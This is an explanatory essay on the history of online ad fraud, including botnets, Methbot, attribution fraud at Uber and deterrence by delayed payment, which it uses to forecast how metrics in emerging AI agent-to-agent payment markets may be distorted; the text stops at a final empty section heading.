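# What the history of ad fraud predicts about metrics in agent-to-agent markets

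## How online ads and AI-agent markets count and pay

Online advertisers pay when a computer records that an ad appeared on a screen, that someone clicked it, or that a sale followed. Software can fake all of these events, and people have used it to make money for more than twenty years. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now buy data, computing and other services from one another. These agent-to-agent markets also rely on metrics, namely payments, ratings, rankings and visits. The history of ad fraud may therefore help predict which of these metrics will become unreliable, and how. Whether it does depends on how similar the two markets are in who counts, what they count and who earns money from it.

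### From an advertiser's budget to a counted event

A shoe company that wants its ads on news sites, for example, may give its budget to an agency, which keeps a commission. The agency loads the campaign into a buying platform, software that bids on ad space for the advertiser. When a reader opens a news page, the publisher's ad server (the program that fills the ad slots) offers the space to an ad exchange, an automated auction. The exchange collects bids from several buying platforms and picks a winner within the bidding window. *Is the future agentic?* (Hann, 2026), an article for the trade body IAB UK, gives this window as 200 to 500 milliseconds. The winning ad then loads on the reader's device.

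The Media Rating Council is the American body that writes the rules for audience measurement and has auditors check the firms that measure. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) requires an ad to have loaded and begun to render before anyone may record an impression, which is one counted display. Nobody needs to have looked at the ad. The publisher, which gains from a high count, can also trigger the charge. Index Exchange's *Using burl to send billing notifications* describes an arrangement in which the publisher notifies the exchange and the buying platforms that an ad has rendered and become billable.

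Several companies between the advertiser and the publisher take a cut of the same event. Exchanges keep a percentage of each winning bid, while publishers' ad servers charge a flat fee, according to The Current's report on a US court ruling against Google. Google (2020) said that its own buying platform charged a standard fee of 15%, and that publishers received more than 69% when both sides used Google's tools. That leaves at most about 16 cents of each advertising dollar for the selling side's software.

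Those figures come from one company and cover its own products. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, studied $123 million of spending by 21 marketers. It found that 29% went to transaction costs and 35% to impressions that were invalid, out of view, impossible to measure or on made-for-advertising sites, which are built to score well on ad metrics and offer readers little. Only 36 cents of each dollar effectively reached consumers. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, 45.1% of spending reached impressions free of those defects and 27.2% went to transaction costs. The benchmark also shows that a price per counted event can mislead. Its lower-performing advertisers paid less per thousand impressions than the better ones ($6.55 against $7.90) but more per thousand impressions that passed the quality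 tests ($13.80 against $11.94).

An advertiser can also pay per click or per acquisition, usually a sale or a sign-up. A sale brings in money, which makes paying per sale look safer, but the seller of the ad still has to use tracking records to show that the ad led to the sale. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2019) describes publishers and agencies that insert false information into those records to claim commissions they did not earn.

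When an agency buys directly from a publisher, both may count the ads delivered, and the contract determines whose count sets the bill. One widely available template is the 4A's/IAB *Standard Terms and Conditions for Internet Advertising*, version 3.0, which two American trade bodies issued in 2010. Under its terms, the bill uses the count from the ad server certified as complying with industry guidelines. If both servers are certified, it uses the count from the outside company that serves ads for the agency, provided that company gives the publisher automated daily reports. If neither is certified, it normally uses the publisher's own count. If the count used for billing is more than 10% lower than the other, the parties try to reconcile the two. If they can't, the agency may either treat the difference as ads the publisher still owes or pay for the billing count plus 10%.

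This is a sensible way to handle honest disagreement, but it doesn't catch a well-disguised bot, because both servers record the same false impression and their counts match.

### Ad fraud and invalid traffic

Gordon and colleagues define ad fraud as practices that misrepresent ad space or pass machines off as people in order to steal advertising budgets. This definition depends on intent, which ad data do not show, so they advise scepticism about all fraud estimates, including those from industry, most of which put fraud at 10–30% of digital ad revenue at the time. Firms that sell fraud detection may overstate fraud, and firms that sell ads may understate it.

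The Media Rating Council defines invalid traffic without reference to intent, as activity that fails certain quality or completeness criteria or otherwise does not belong in the count. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), a reply to a critical blog post, explains that the council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that "cannot always be discerned".

Invalid traffic and fraud overlap. The 3ve botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control) involved both. According to the US indictment, more than 1.7 million machines downloaded fabricated web pages and loaded the ads on them. Traffic can also be invalid without being fraudulent. HTTP Archive runs a crawler that records how web pages are built. Its visits are invalid for ad measurement, but it declares itself to be a bot, has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013,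 and is not trying to earn ad revenue. Fraud can also occur without invalid traffic. An exchange or agency can misstate the bids it holds to move a price or raise its commission, and the advertiser loses money even if every viewer is a real person. The council's description of fraud as the narrower concept is correct for traffic but leaves out cheating by intermediaries.

Fiducia's benchmark put the spending lost to invalid traffic at 0.1% in the second quarter of 2026, a tiny fraction of the older fraud estimates. The benchmark and the older estimates do not refute each other, because they cover different years and advertisers, and the benchmark can include only detected invalid traffic.

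### From a catalogue to a paid request

Suppose a company's agent is preparing a report on shipping and needs current freight prices. It first has to find a seller. One place to look is the Bazaar, a catalogue run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, where sellers list what they offer, their terms, and the address to pay. If several listings fit, the agent has to choose between them using whatever information is available, such as the descriptions and prices, a ranking, other buyers' ratings, and perhaps the number of past payments.

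Payment can then run over x402, a protocol named after the web's long-unused status code "402 Payment Required". According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of AI agents on public blockchains, the buying agent first requests the data, and the server returns the 402 code with its payment requirements. The agent then repeats the request with a cryptographically signed payment attached. According to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a service called a facilitator submits the signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and a stablecoin, usually the dollar-pegged USDC, moves from buyer to seller. The sums are small, commonly a fixed tenth of a cent per call.

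The server sends the freight prices. The buyer may then leave feedback for later customers, for example in a public registry built on ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents and their reputations on a blockchain.

Here the count comes from the blockchain rather than an ad server. The blockchain records every settlement, or completed payment, and anyone can add them up. The record is reliable about the transfer itself but omits nearly everything else a buyer would want to know, such as whether the data arrived, whether they were any good, and whether one person controls both wallets. It also doesn't label payments as x402, so they look like any other authorised USDC transfers of the same type.

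A fake ad impression takes money from an advertiser as soon as the bill goes out. Operators who fake a settlement in an agent market pay themselves, so nobody else loses anything at that moment. Unlike ad fraud, faking settlements becomes profitable only when a third party rewards the settlement count, for example a catalogue that ranks sellers by it, an investor impressed by growth, or a promotion that hands out tokens for activity.

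### Shopping agents, advertising agents and agents that sell services

People often run together three kinds of trade under the heading of agent commerce, and the evidence for each is different.

Agents that shop for people usually deal with ordinary stores. The most quoted figures come from the software company Adobe, which reported that on Black Friday 2025 AI-driven traffic to US retail sites was up 805% on the year before and agents drove more than $22 billion in online sales worldwide. Ayers, who heads a company that sells identity verification, cites these figures in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* as proof that the agent economy has arrived. But a shopper who follows a chatbot's link and then pays by hand could count as AI-driven traffic even though no agent bought anything. Ayers also writes that, as of January 2026, agents were only beginning to book travel and complete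 small orders without a human.

Agents also buy and sell advertising. Koran, in *Agentic advertising protocols and privacy*, distinguishes planning a campaign, where decisions change over weeks or months, from running it, where they change in near real time. Agents are better suited to planning for now. Hann reports that each call to an outside service adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so consulting a few agents in turn would take up all the time available for an auction. IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, proposes to reduce this delay by running the agents inside the auction platform's infrastructure. In March 2026, Hann found few deployments in production and recommended small tests for late that year.

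The MediaPost column *Is A2A2A The New B2C?* describes a live purchase in which a buyer's bot requested ad space and a seller's bot offered a package of television ads from LG Ads. A measurement company had recently rated 15% of LG Ads' impressions as invalid, and the columnist wondered how much of the audience was also bots. The question is fair, because the agents trade the same impressions as before, including the fraudulent ones.

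In the freight-price example, agents sell services to other agents. This trade is already large by number of payments, with more than 136 million x402 settlements on the blockchain Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, though Ling and colleagues could show only about $188,000 reaching a service they could name. The legitimate customer in this trade is a machine, so it is the hardest test for lessons from online advertising, where the central question was whether a human was present.

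### When a lesson from advertising carries over

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ling and colleagues call the settlement count a "Goodhart metric" in this sense. But this broad version of the law doesn't distinguish a number that is merely imprecise from one that someone earns money by distorting.

Estimates of ad effects are often imprecise. Gordon and colleagues cite 25 display-advertising experiments by Lewis and Rao, each with at least 500,000 people. Most still left a confidence interval wider than 100% around the return on the money spent, because purchases vary so much for other reasons that the effect of an ad is hard to detect. Nobody gains from that noise, and a bigger sample reduces it, but a bigger sample doesn't correct the distortion from faked clicks. People who fake traffic also adapt to countermeasures.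 The Media Rating Council warns that blocking suspect traffic before an ad appears can reveal the detection method to whoever produces the traffic. Imprecision also makes distortion harder to detect. An advertiser who cannot tell whether a campaign made or lost money is unlikely to notice, from sales alone, that a tenth of the audience was fake.

We should expect a failure seen in advertising to recur in an agent market only where the conditions that produced it are also present. Four conditions matter most: payment is per counted event, those events are easy to imitate, the buyer cannot observe the value, and intermediaries earn more when volume rises. Advertising had all four at once, so its history cannot show which of them a market could lack and still fail in the same way. The forecast is therefore weaker for an agent market that has only some of them.

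Payment per counted event is older than the web. Newspapers overstated their circulation to raise ad prices, and the print trade set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations to check them. An agent that sells data by the call has the same incentive to inflate its count, because it earns more from every extra call, useful or not. When the settlement count is used to measure popularity, this incentive exists only where someone rewards a high count.

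Genuine activity is easy to fake in both markets. A web server delivers ads whenever a computer requests a page, and publishers seldom demand proof that a person is there. With x402, the facilitator covers the network fee, so an operator can move money between its own wallets for almost nothing. Several familiar warning signs are also less useful in agent markets. Rapid, regular, identical payments of a fraction of a cent would look suspicious among human shoppers, but Ling and colleagues point out that honest agents pay this way.

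Buyers' ability to observe the value of what they buy varies far more among agent services than it did among ads. The shoe company never meets the reader. An agent that buys freight prices can check a few against a second source, and one that buys computer code can run it, but an agent that pays for legal analysis may be no more able to judge its value than the shoe company is to judge an ad's. The forecast should therefore differ by service.

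The comparison between ad markets and agent markets is weakest for intermediaries' incentives. An ad exchange that takes a percentage earns money on a fake impression until somebody catches it. Gordon and colleagues cite a proof by Wilbur and Zhu that, under general conditions, an ad platform's revenue may rise when it fails to detect fraud, even if advertisers lower their bids to allow for it. An x402 facilitator pays a fee for each settlement it submits, so fake volume costs it money when only that fee is considered. It would have a reason to tolerate fake volume if handling a large share of the traffic brought other benefits, such as investment or a stronger market position, but the blockchain does not record those motives.

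## How fake clicks and views were produced, and why it paid

A person who fakes a click or an ad view spends something to produce it, and earns money only if nobody detects the fake before the payout. Write r for the payout, c for the production cost, d for the chance that someone catches the fake before the payout, and L for the penalty that then follows. The faker always bears the cost, receives r with probability 1 − d and loses L with probability d:

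expected profit = (1 − d)r − c − dL

Faking therefore pays while d is below (r − c)/(r + L). The penalty L covers whatever the faker loses on top of the missing payout, such as a closed account or honest earnings that the ad network withholds.

### The profit on one click and one view

*Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) estimates that clicks from one large botnet were priced at 10 to 30 cents each. When someone clicks a search ad on another company's site, the search engine typically passes 70% of the price to that site's publisher and keeps the rest. At 10 cents a click, r is therefore 7 cents, or less if middlemen take a share. For video ads, the security company White Ops assumed an average price of $13 per thousand views (Krebs on Security, 2016), so r is at most 1.3 cents per view.

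Production costs are much harder to document, so the table uses assumed costs of 1 cent per click and a tenth of a cent per view. It shows how low the chance of detection must be for faking to be profitable.

| Fake event | Payout | Cost | No penalty | Penalty equal to the payout | Penalty ten times the payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 7 cents | 1 cent | 86% | 43% | 8% |
| Video ad view | 1.3 cents | 0.1 cent | 92% | 46% | 8% |
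| Either, with free production | as above | 0 | 100% | 50% | 9% |

As c falls towards zero, the limit rises towards r/(r + L). With no penalty, that is 100%, so free fakes are profitable at any detection rate below 100%. If a filter catches 95% of an operator's fakes, the operator can send twenty times as many and earn the same income as with no filter. Without a penalty, better detection reduces what each free fake earns but never makes stopping more profitable. With a penalty of ten times the payout, even free fakes lose money once the filter catches more than about 9% of them.

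Well-known publishers have more to lose if they are caught faking clicks. Pearce and colleagues point out that such a publisher would lose its reputation, and then its income if the ad network expelled it. An obscure publisher may have no reputation to lose and may be able to rejoin the network through a different middleman. They say this is why click fraud is rampant among little-known publishers.

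The formula leaves out fixed costs such as writing the software, which favour large operations because they can spread the expense over more events. It also leaves out punishment after the payout, including prison.

### Publishers, rivals, traffic sellers and infected computers

In the simplest scheme, a publisher clicks the ads on its own site. The publisher gets its 70% of the payment for each click, the search engine keeps the other 30% unless it later refunds the advertiser, and the advertiser pays for a fake visitor. Publishers have also used short scripts or hired people to click, but by 2014 ad networks could easily detect both, according to Pearce and colleagues.

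Nobody pays a rival for its fake clicks, so its r is whatever it gains when a competitor's ad disappears. If a florist has a budget of $100 a day and pays $2 a click, fifty fake clicks use up the budget and remove its ad until the next morning. The rival florist then has less competition for customers and ad space.

Publishers can also buy traffic. They pay a seller for each visitor and profit if the ads on their pages earn more than the visitors cost. The publisher may not know that the visitors are software, and long chains of middlemen make fake visitors harder to notice. A search engine lets a large site show its ads, the large site lets smaller sites do the same, and each keeps a cut. Pearce and colleagues followed chains up to 13 web domains long. Some middlemen mix fake clicks with real ones, so even a reputable publisher can pass them on unknowingly.

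An operator can use malware to generate fake clicks and views on other people's computers. The owners pay for the electricity and the internet connection, so each extra click costs the operator almost nothing. The clicks also come from ordinary household connections, which makes them harder to detect. The operator still needs a way to collect the money, such as posing as a publisher or an ad network, so large operations usually combine several of these schemes.

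### ZeroAccess

Researchers first reported the ZeroAccess malware in 2009. By 2010 its operators were mainly using it to spread fake antivirus software, and in 2011 they switched to click fraud and Bitcoin mining. The security company Symantec estimated that ZeroAccess had infected more than 1.9 million computers by August 2013.

Pearce and colleagues describe two click-fraud programs that ran on these machines. One opened a hidden browser window, visited a publisher's page from a list, clicked an ad and went on to the next page. It did nothing on the advertiser's site, so it never produced a sale. The other, which the researchers named Serpent, waited until the computer's owner clicked a search result and sent that person to a related advertiser instead. Ad networks found these clicks very hard to detect, because a real person made each one and might even buy something.

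In December 2013 Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that controlled the ZeroAccess botnet's clicking. This gave researchers an unusual chance to measure it, using one top ad network's click records from the surrounding days. A traffic seller whose clicks collapsed in the hour of the seizure might have depended on ZeroAccess, but honest sellers' clicks could also fall abruptly, for example when an advertiser ran out of budget. So the researchers also checked how much of each seller's traffic came from parts of the internet with known infections, and whether the clicks returned when the operators sent out new software. They identified 54 dependent sellers with high confidence.

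Those sellers produced more than 100,000 clicks a day. Pearce and colleagues doubled this to allow for sellers whose traffic was too thin or too mixed to classify, then multiplied by five because only 367 of the 1,766 fraudulent click paths they had sampled passed through their partner's network. That gives about a million fake clicks a day, which at 10 cents each would cost advertisers about $100,000. They call this a best guess that could be wrong by as much as a factor of ten. The figure is close to a separate estimate by the security company Sophos of up to $2.7 million a month. How much of the money reached the operators is unknown, because every middleman took a share.

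$100,000 a day across 1.9 million computers is about 5 cents per computer. The business can only work if each additional infected computer costs the operator almost nothing to run.

The ad network's one economic defence was smart pricing, which cuts the price of a publisher's clicks when few of them lead to sales. In the researchers' simplified example, two sites each send 100 real visitors, of whom 10 buy something, and one of the sites adds 100 fake clicks. Its conversion rate (sales per click) is then half the other's, so the network halves its price per click, and its 200 clicks earn the same as the honest site's 100. In practice the adjustment was less exact. The sellers linked to ZeroAccess had conversion rates up to three times lower and received lower prices, but their clicks still sold for 10 to 30 cents.

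The seizure did not end ZeroAccess either. Its infected machines also passed software to one another directly, so the operators distributed an updated program within hours. The next day they sent another version that stopped the clicking and contained the words "WHITE FLAG". They resumed in March 2014 without the search hijacking. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* reports that the botnet later went silent for six months, then returned on a smaller scale.

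### Methbot and 3ve

Methbot used rented servers instead of infected computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, Aleksandr Zhukov ran the scheme from September 2014 to December 2016 through a purported ad network called Media Methane. Other ad networks paid Media Methane to place ads, mostly video, on publishers' websites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, which he passed off as pages of more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*. The software imitated a person scrolling, moving a mouse and stopping videos partway through. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of major US internet providers so that the servers looked like home computers.

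Zhukov had to pay for servers, IP addresses and a team of programmers, so his fake traffic cost more to produce than a botnet's. But, as White Ops pointed out, he did not need a constant supply of infected machines.

Estimates of Methbot's earnings differ widely. White Ops estimated that Methbot could serve more than 300 million ad views a day, and multiplied that capacity by an average market price to get earnings of $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day. In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a loss figure of $7.6 million for the whole scheme, which is less than three days' earnings at the low end of the White Ops estimate. The court's figure came from Google's calculation of what advertisers had paid for traffic from Methbot's addresses. Sentencing rules require only a reasonable estimate, so the true loss may have been higher, but the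 court's figure is better evidence because it is based on payments.

It also suggests a much lower payout per view than the 1.3 cents in the table. The Justice Department says Methbot faked "billions" of views. Even if it faked only two billion, advertisers lost an average of less than 0.4 cents on each. At that payout, with a production cost of 0.1 cent per view and no penalty, faking views would stop being profitable once the chance of detection reached about 74%.

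Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million. Police arrested him in Bulgaria in 2018, and a US jury convicted him in May 2021. That November the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. On appeal he argued that some of a business partner's customers wanted non-human traffic for their own purposes, such as raising their websites' ratings. The trial judge had found "zero or close to zero evidence" that the scheme had any legitimate purpose, and the appeals court agreed.

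The operators of 3ve (the botnet of 1.7 million computers described earlier) also posed as an ad network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* dates their scheme from December 2015 to October 2018. Their control servers checked whether security companies had flagged individual infected computers as sources of fraud, which was meant to lower d in the formula. According to the department's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*, the leader of 3ve, Sergey Ovsyannikov, had also helped Methbot's operators imitate human behaviour and evade detection software. The two schemes therefore shared some expertise, although they used different machines.

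Businesses paid more than $29 million for 3ve's fake views. After Ovsyannikov's arrest in Malaysia in October 2018, the FBI took control of 23 internet domains the botnet depended on and searched 89 servers. He and Yevgeniy Timchenko pleaded guilty in September 2019. By May 2022, the courts had sentenced both men, and Switzerland had handed over $15.1 million in proceeds, about half of what the victims had paid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*. A third man, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large.

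These punishments are severe, but Zhukov's sentence came almost five years after Methbot stopped, and five of the eight defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the indictments in 2018. The prospect of prison does little to deter an operator who expects to stay out of reach of US courts.

### Trapdoor

Mobile apps also give fraudsters access to other people's devices. On 19 May 2026 HUMAN Security, which had investigated Methbot under an earlier name, announced that it had disrupted an operation on Android phones that it calls Trapdoor. People had downloaded the operation's 455 apps more than 24 million times (*HUMAN's Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme*, 2026).

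*Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (Abel, Joye and colleagues) describes a scheme in two stages. A person first installed what looked like a useful app, such as a PDF reader. The app then showed ads claiming that it was out of date, and anyone who accepted the "update" received a second app from the same operators. This second app opened hidden web pages, requested ads for them and clicked on the ads by imitating taps and swipes. The operators owned the pages and could spend the income on more ads to attract more installs.

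The second app also checked how it had been installed, and committed fraud only if the user had come through the operators' own ads. If someone had downloaded it directly from the app store, as a security researcher probably would, it behaved normally. Trapdoor's operators distinguished the two cases using ordinary marketing software that tells app makers which ad led to an install. SlopAds, an earlier operation with 224 apps and more than 38 million downloads, used the same trick. Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025) uncovered it in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*.

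At its peak, Trapdoor sent 659 million bid requests a day. A bid request only offers ad space for auction, and many never lead to a paid view, so this number does not show how much Trapdoor earned. HUMAN also sells protection against such schemes, and Methbot is a reason to be cautious about estimates based on traffic.

Trapdoor's economics differ from Methbot's. The operators had to pay for ads to gain each new phone, but once the second app was running, they could spread that cost over all the fake views it produced. Each fake view may therefore cost almost nothing, even if the phone was expensive to acquire. Daily Security Review's *Trapdoor Android Ad Fraud Scheme Generated 659M Fake Bids* reports that Google removed the apps from its store. Abel, Joye and their colleagues were still finding new batches of apps and domains while writing their report.

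### Paying publishers later

Cheating partners are often small, anonymous or abroad, so an advertiser that sues them may recover nothing. *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) proposes that advertisers, who already pay partners after the work is done, wait longer to pay. The delay gives advertisers more time to discover fraud, and a partner they catch loses more unpaid earnings.

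Suppose an ad network has a 20% chance each month of discovering a partner that fakes clicks. If it pays after one month, d, the chance of catching the partner before payment, is 20%. If it pays after four months, the partner has to escape discovery four times, and d rises to 59%. With a payout of 7 cents, a production cost of 1 cent and no other penalty, the expected profit on a fake click falls from 4.6 cents to 1.9 cents. If the click costs 3 cents to produce, the same delay turns an expected profit of 2.6 cents into a loss of about 0.1 cents.

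Delaying payment costs an honest partner much less than a fraudulent one, because the honest partner can expect the money to arrive. Edelman, in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*, adds a bonus to compensate honest partners for waiting. The advertiser can pay for the bonus from what it saves on fraud.

Edelman applied the idea to affiliates, partners who earn commission by sending customers to a merchant. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* reports his estimate that a delay of two to four months could have removed more than 70% of the fraud at one large network without reducing profits. The network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007. He calculated what would have happened at that network, so the estimate does not show how cheats would have adapted to a real delay.

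If a fake click costs nothing to produce and the cheat loses only fake earnings, delaying payment reduces the cheat's expected profit but never makes it negative. Delay deters more when joining the network costs something or when the partner could also lose honest income. It doesn't deter a rival who clicks to drain a competitor's budget, because that rival receives no payment. A buying agent also can't delay an ordinary x402 payment, because the money moves during the request.

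### Whether an ad platform gains from fraud

Delayed payment also works only if the ad platform wants to find cheats. Wilbur and Zhu studied this incentive in a search engine that auctions ad space for each keyword. They begin with an auction in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid and all advertisers know what share of clicks is fake. Each advertiser then lowers its bid by that share. If a fifth of the clicks are fake, a click that was worth $1 is worth 80 cents. The search engine charges for 125 clicks for every 100 real ones, and 125 clicks at 80 cents bring in the same $100 as before.

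Wilbur and Zhu find that click fraud can raise or lower a search engine's revenue when advertisers are uncertain how much fraud there is, or when the search engine ranks ads partly by how often people click them. The direction depends on competition for the keyword. Revenue falls where competition is strong, because advertisers cut their budgets to protect themselves. Where competition is weak, fraud can move money from the winning advertiser to the search engine.

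In a simplified example, competition between advertisers determines whether fake clicks raise or lower a search engine's revenue. Two florists bid for an ad; the first values a real click at $3 and the second at $1. Fake clicks affect only the first florist and make up a fifth of its total. The first florist lowers its bid to $2.40, still wins and still pays the second's bid of $1 per click, but for 125 clicks instead of 100. The search engine earns 25% more. If the first florist valued a real click at only $1.10, its bid would fall to 88 cents. The second florist would then win and pay 88 cents for each of 100 clicks, and the search engine would earn 12% less than it would without fake clicks.

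Mungamuru and Weis (2008) were more optimistic than Wilbur and Zhu. *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* models publishers, advertisers and ad networks, and finds that the networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Google, which has an interest in the answer, lists the paper among its research publications. Competition between networks may explain part of the difference, since an advertiser that can move its budget to a cleaner network is a greater threat to a network than one that can only lower its bid.

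Chen, Kumar and Ray's *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* models a network that chooses both its detection software and how much it pays publishers. The two choices affect each other. A higher payment gives an honest publisher more to lose if the network expels it, but it also raises r, the payout on every fake that gets through.

The ZeroAccess evidence suggests incentives differ along the chain. The ad network at the top lowered its prices for suspicious traffic and gave researchers its records. Further down, every middleman earned a share of each fake click, and Pearce and colleagues saw little reason for any of them to enforce a rule requiring publishers to identify their traffic sources.

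## How advertising metrics came apart from sales

Even an advertiser that avoids every bot can pay for real clicks, see sales follow, and still gain nothing if the people who clicked would have bought anyway. The advertiser wants incrementality, meaning sales that would not have happened without the ad. No server can record it, because it depends on what people would have done without the ad. The most reliable way to estimate it is to withhold the ad from a randomly chosen group and compare that group's purchases with everyone else's.

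### eBay's paid-search experiments

eBay used to pay search engines to show its ad to people who searched for its name. Someone who typed "ebay shoes" saw the ad just above a free link to the same site. If that person clicked the ad and bought a pair, eBay paid for the click and its records credited the ad with the sale.

In 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and kept buying them on Google for comparison. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that free links picked up 99.5% of the lost clicks, so eBay had been paying for visitors who would almost all have come anyway.

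People who search for eBay by name are an extreme case, so eBay also tested ads on searches that don't mention it. It switched off those ads in about 30% of US regions for two months. Sales there were only 0.66% lower than expected from sales in the regions that kept the ads, a difference that chance could explain. Blake and colleagues estimate that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on the ads. The confidence interval is wide, but it excludes a profit. A conventional analysis of eBay's spending and sales, even with adjustments for region and date, put the return at more than 1,600%. That figure was far too high because people who are about to buy something also search more, and therefore click more ads.

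The ads increased purchases by new and infrequent customers, but most of the spending went on frequent customers, whose purchases did not change. A little-known shop has fewer frequent customers and might get a much better return. The experiments also measured only short-term sales. Within those limits, they are strong evidence that advertising metrics can diverge from sales without fraud.

### From impressions to attributed sales

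Advertisers have tried to solve this problem by paying for events closer to a sale. Impressions are easy to fake, as Methbot showed. Some publishers also stack several ads in one slot, so all of them load but only the top one is visible.

A click is supposed to show interest, but botnets can produce clicks for almost nothing, and people click by accident. Uber once showed half of an audience an ad that needed one click and the other half an ad that needed two. The two-click version got about 97% fewer clicks, according to Digiday's *How Uber took its programmatic advertising in-house*. The drop suggests that few of the single clicks came from people who wanted a ride, though 97% is not a fraud rate, because an extra step also puts off some interested people.

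Advertisers who pay for impressions can require that the ads be viewable. Under the usual rule, a display ad is viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one second. This excludes ads that nobody scrolls down to, but Methbot's software could scroll. A publisher with real readers can also raise its viewability score by surrounding a few lines of text with ads.

App makers often pay for ads per install. A cheat can install an app on fake phones, or claim credit for an install that a real person made without seeing an ad. Paying per sale instead makes the fake phones useless unless the cheat also buys things on them, but it doesn't stop false claims of credit.

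### Claiming credit for someone else's customer

App makers need some way to decide which ad led to an install. Many hire an attribution firm, which looks for the last recorded ad click on the same phone and credits the ad network that reported it. Kevin Frisch, who ran Uber's performance marketing in 2017, described how networks exploited this. Birmingham, in *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, retells his account, which runs as follows:

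1. The fraudster publishes a useful app, for example one that extends battery life, and someone installs it and gives it wide access to the phone.
2. Later that person decides to get Uber, without having seen an ad, and starts typing its name into the app store.
3. The battery app detects this and sends a fake ad click from the phone.
4. The person installs Uber. The attribution firm finds a click from moments earlier and credits the network behind it.
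5. The new rider takes a first trip and pays by card, and Uber owes the network $20.

A cruder method is click flooding. The network reports fake clicks for as many phones as possible and waits for some of their owners to install the app on their own.

Uber paid for ads based on customers' first trips rather than clicks or installs, so its case is a good test of the idea that paying for outcomes ends fraud. This rule kept out bots, which can't take trips, but attribution fraud remained extremely profitable. A real customer takes and pays for the trip, and the fraudster only has to fake a click to claim credit for it. This fraud is also harder to detect, because anyone who checks the customer finds a real person with a real credit card.

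Suppose 10,000 people a month would start using Uber without any advertising. Network A runs good ads and brings in 500 more. Network B persuades nobody, but attaches its clicks to 4,000 of the people who would have started anyway.

| | Riders claimed | Payment at $20 each | Extra riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 500 | $10,000 | 500 |
| Network B | 4,000 | $80,000 | 0 |

Uber's reports would show that both networks charged the same price per rider and that B delivered eight times as many riders. B could cut its price to $15 and look like the better deal.

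Paying for outcomes therefore stops people from faking the outcome, but they can still falsely claim to have caused it. To prevent both, an advertiser would have to pay only for outcomes that would not have happened without the ads, and measuring those requires a control group. Digiday reports that Uber replaced cost per first trip with cost per incremental first trip, which it calculated by running control groups within its campaigns. However, an advertiser that uses a control group gives up the customers it could have won there, and small campaigns produce estimates too noisy to base a bill on. The advertiser also has to assign people to the groups itself, since an ad network could put the people most likely to buy in the group that sees ads.

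### Uber switches off its ads

Uber found the problem by accident. Its ads kept appearing on the right-wing site Breitbart after Frisch thought he had cancelled them, so he stopped using every network that might work with the site. This cut about a tenth of the nearly $150 million a year Uber spent on finding riders, and the number of new riders did not fall. He then looked through the log files and eventually cut $100 million of the annual spending. By his account, Uber "basically saw no change" in installs.

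AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* describes the same events based on Uber's complaint. When Uber suspended its paid campaign in March 2017, total installs did not drop substantially, and organic installs (those not credited to an ad) rose by almost exactly as much as paid installs fell.

This evidence is anecdotal because Uber compared two periods without a control group. Growth or publicity could have hidden a real loss, although much of the publicity at the time came from a campaign urging people to delete the app. The rise in organic installs is weaker evidence than it seems. Every install is either paid or organic, so if the total stays the same, organic installs must rise when paid installs fall.

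The logs are better evidence of fraud, if the complaint describes them correctly. One flashlight app supposedly produced 55,430 clicks a day on Uber ads, although only 54,735 people a day used it. Two related networks, BidMotion and Hydrane, said they had bought most of their ads through exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it was unaware of any such purchases. The two networks also rarely supplied the phone's identification number, so the attribution firm had to match nearly all of their clicks to installs by probability, which makes false claims easier.

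The lawsuits never settled the question. Uber sued its agency, Fetch, in 2017 and withdrew the complaint in late 2018. In June 2019 it sued five ad networks that it said had received $70 million through Fetch between 2015 and 2017. According to Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2020), the parent company of Taptica, one of the five networks, paid $1.7 million to settle in December 2020, without any court finding of wrongdoing.

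Another network, Phunware, sued Uber in 2017 for $3 million in unpaid invoices, according to Reed Smith (2021), Uber's law firm. Uber countersued for up to $17 million. AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware* describes Uber's allegations that most of the installs credited to Phunware came from click flooding, and that Phunware's scripts inserted random app names into reports to hide where the ads had run. In one case, Phunware allegedly reported a pornography search site as the game Temple Run 2. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2020) records a settlement in which the company and its insurers agreed to pay Uber $6 million and both sides denied wrongdoing. The two settlements total $7.7 million, less than a tenth of what Frisch says he cut from a single year's spending.

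### JPMorgan Chase and the 400,000 websites

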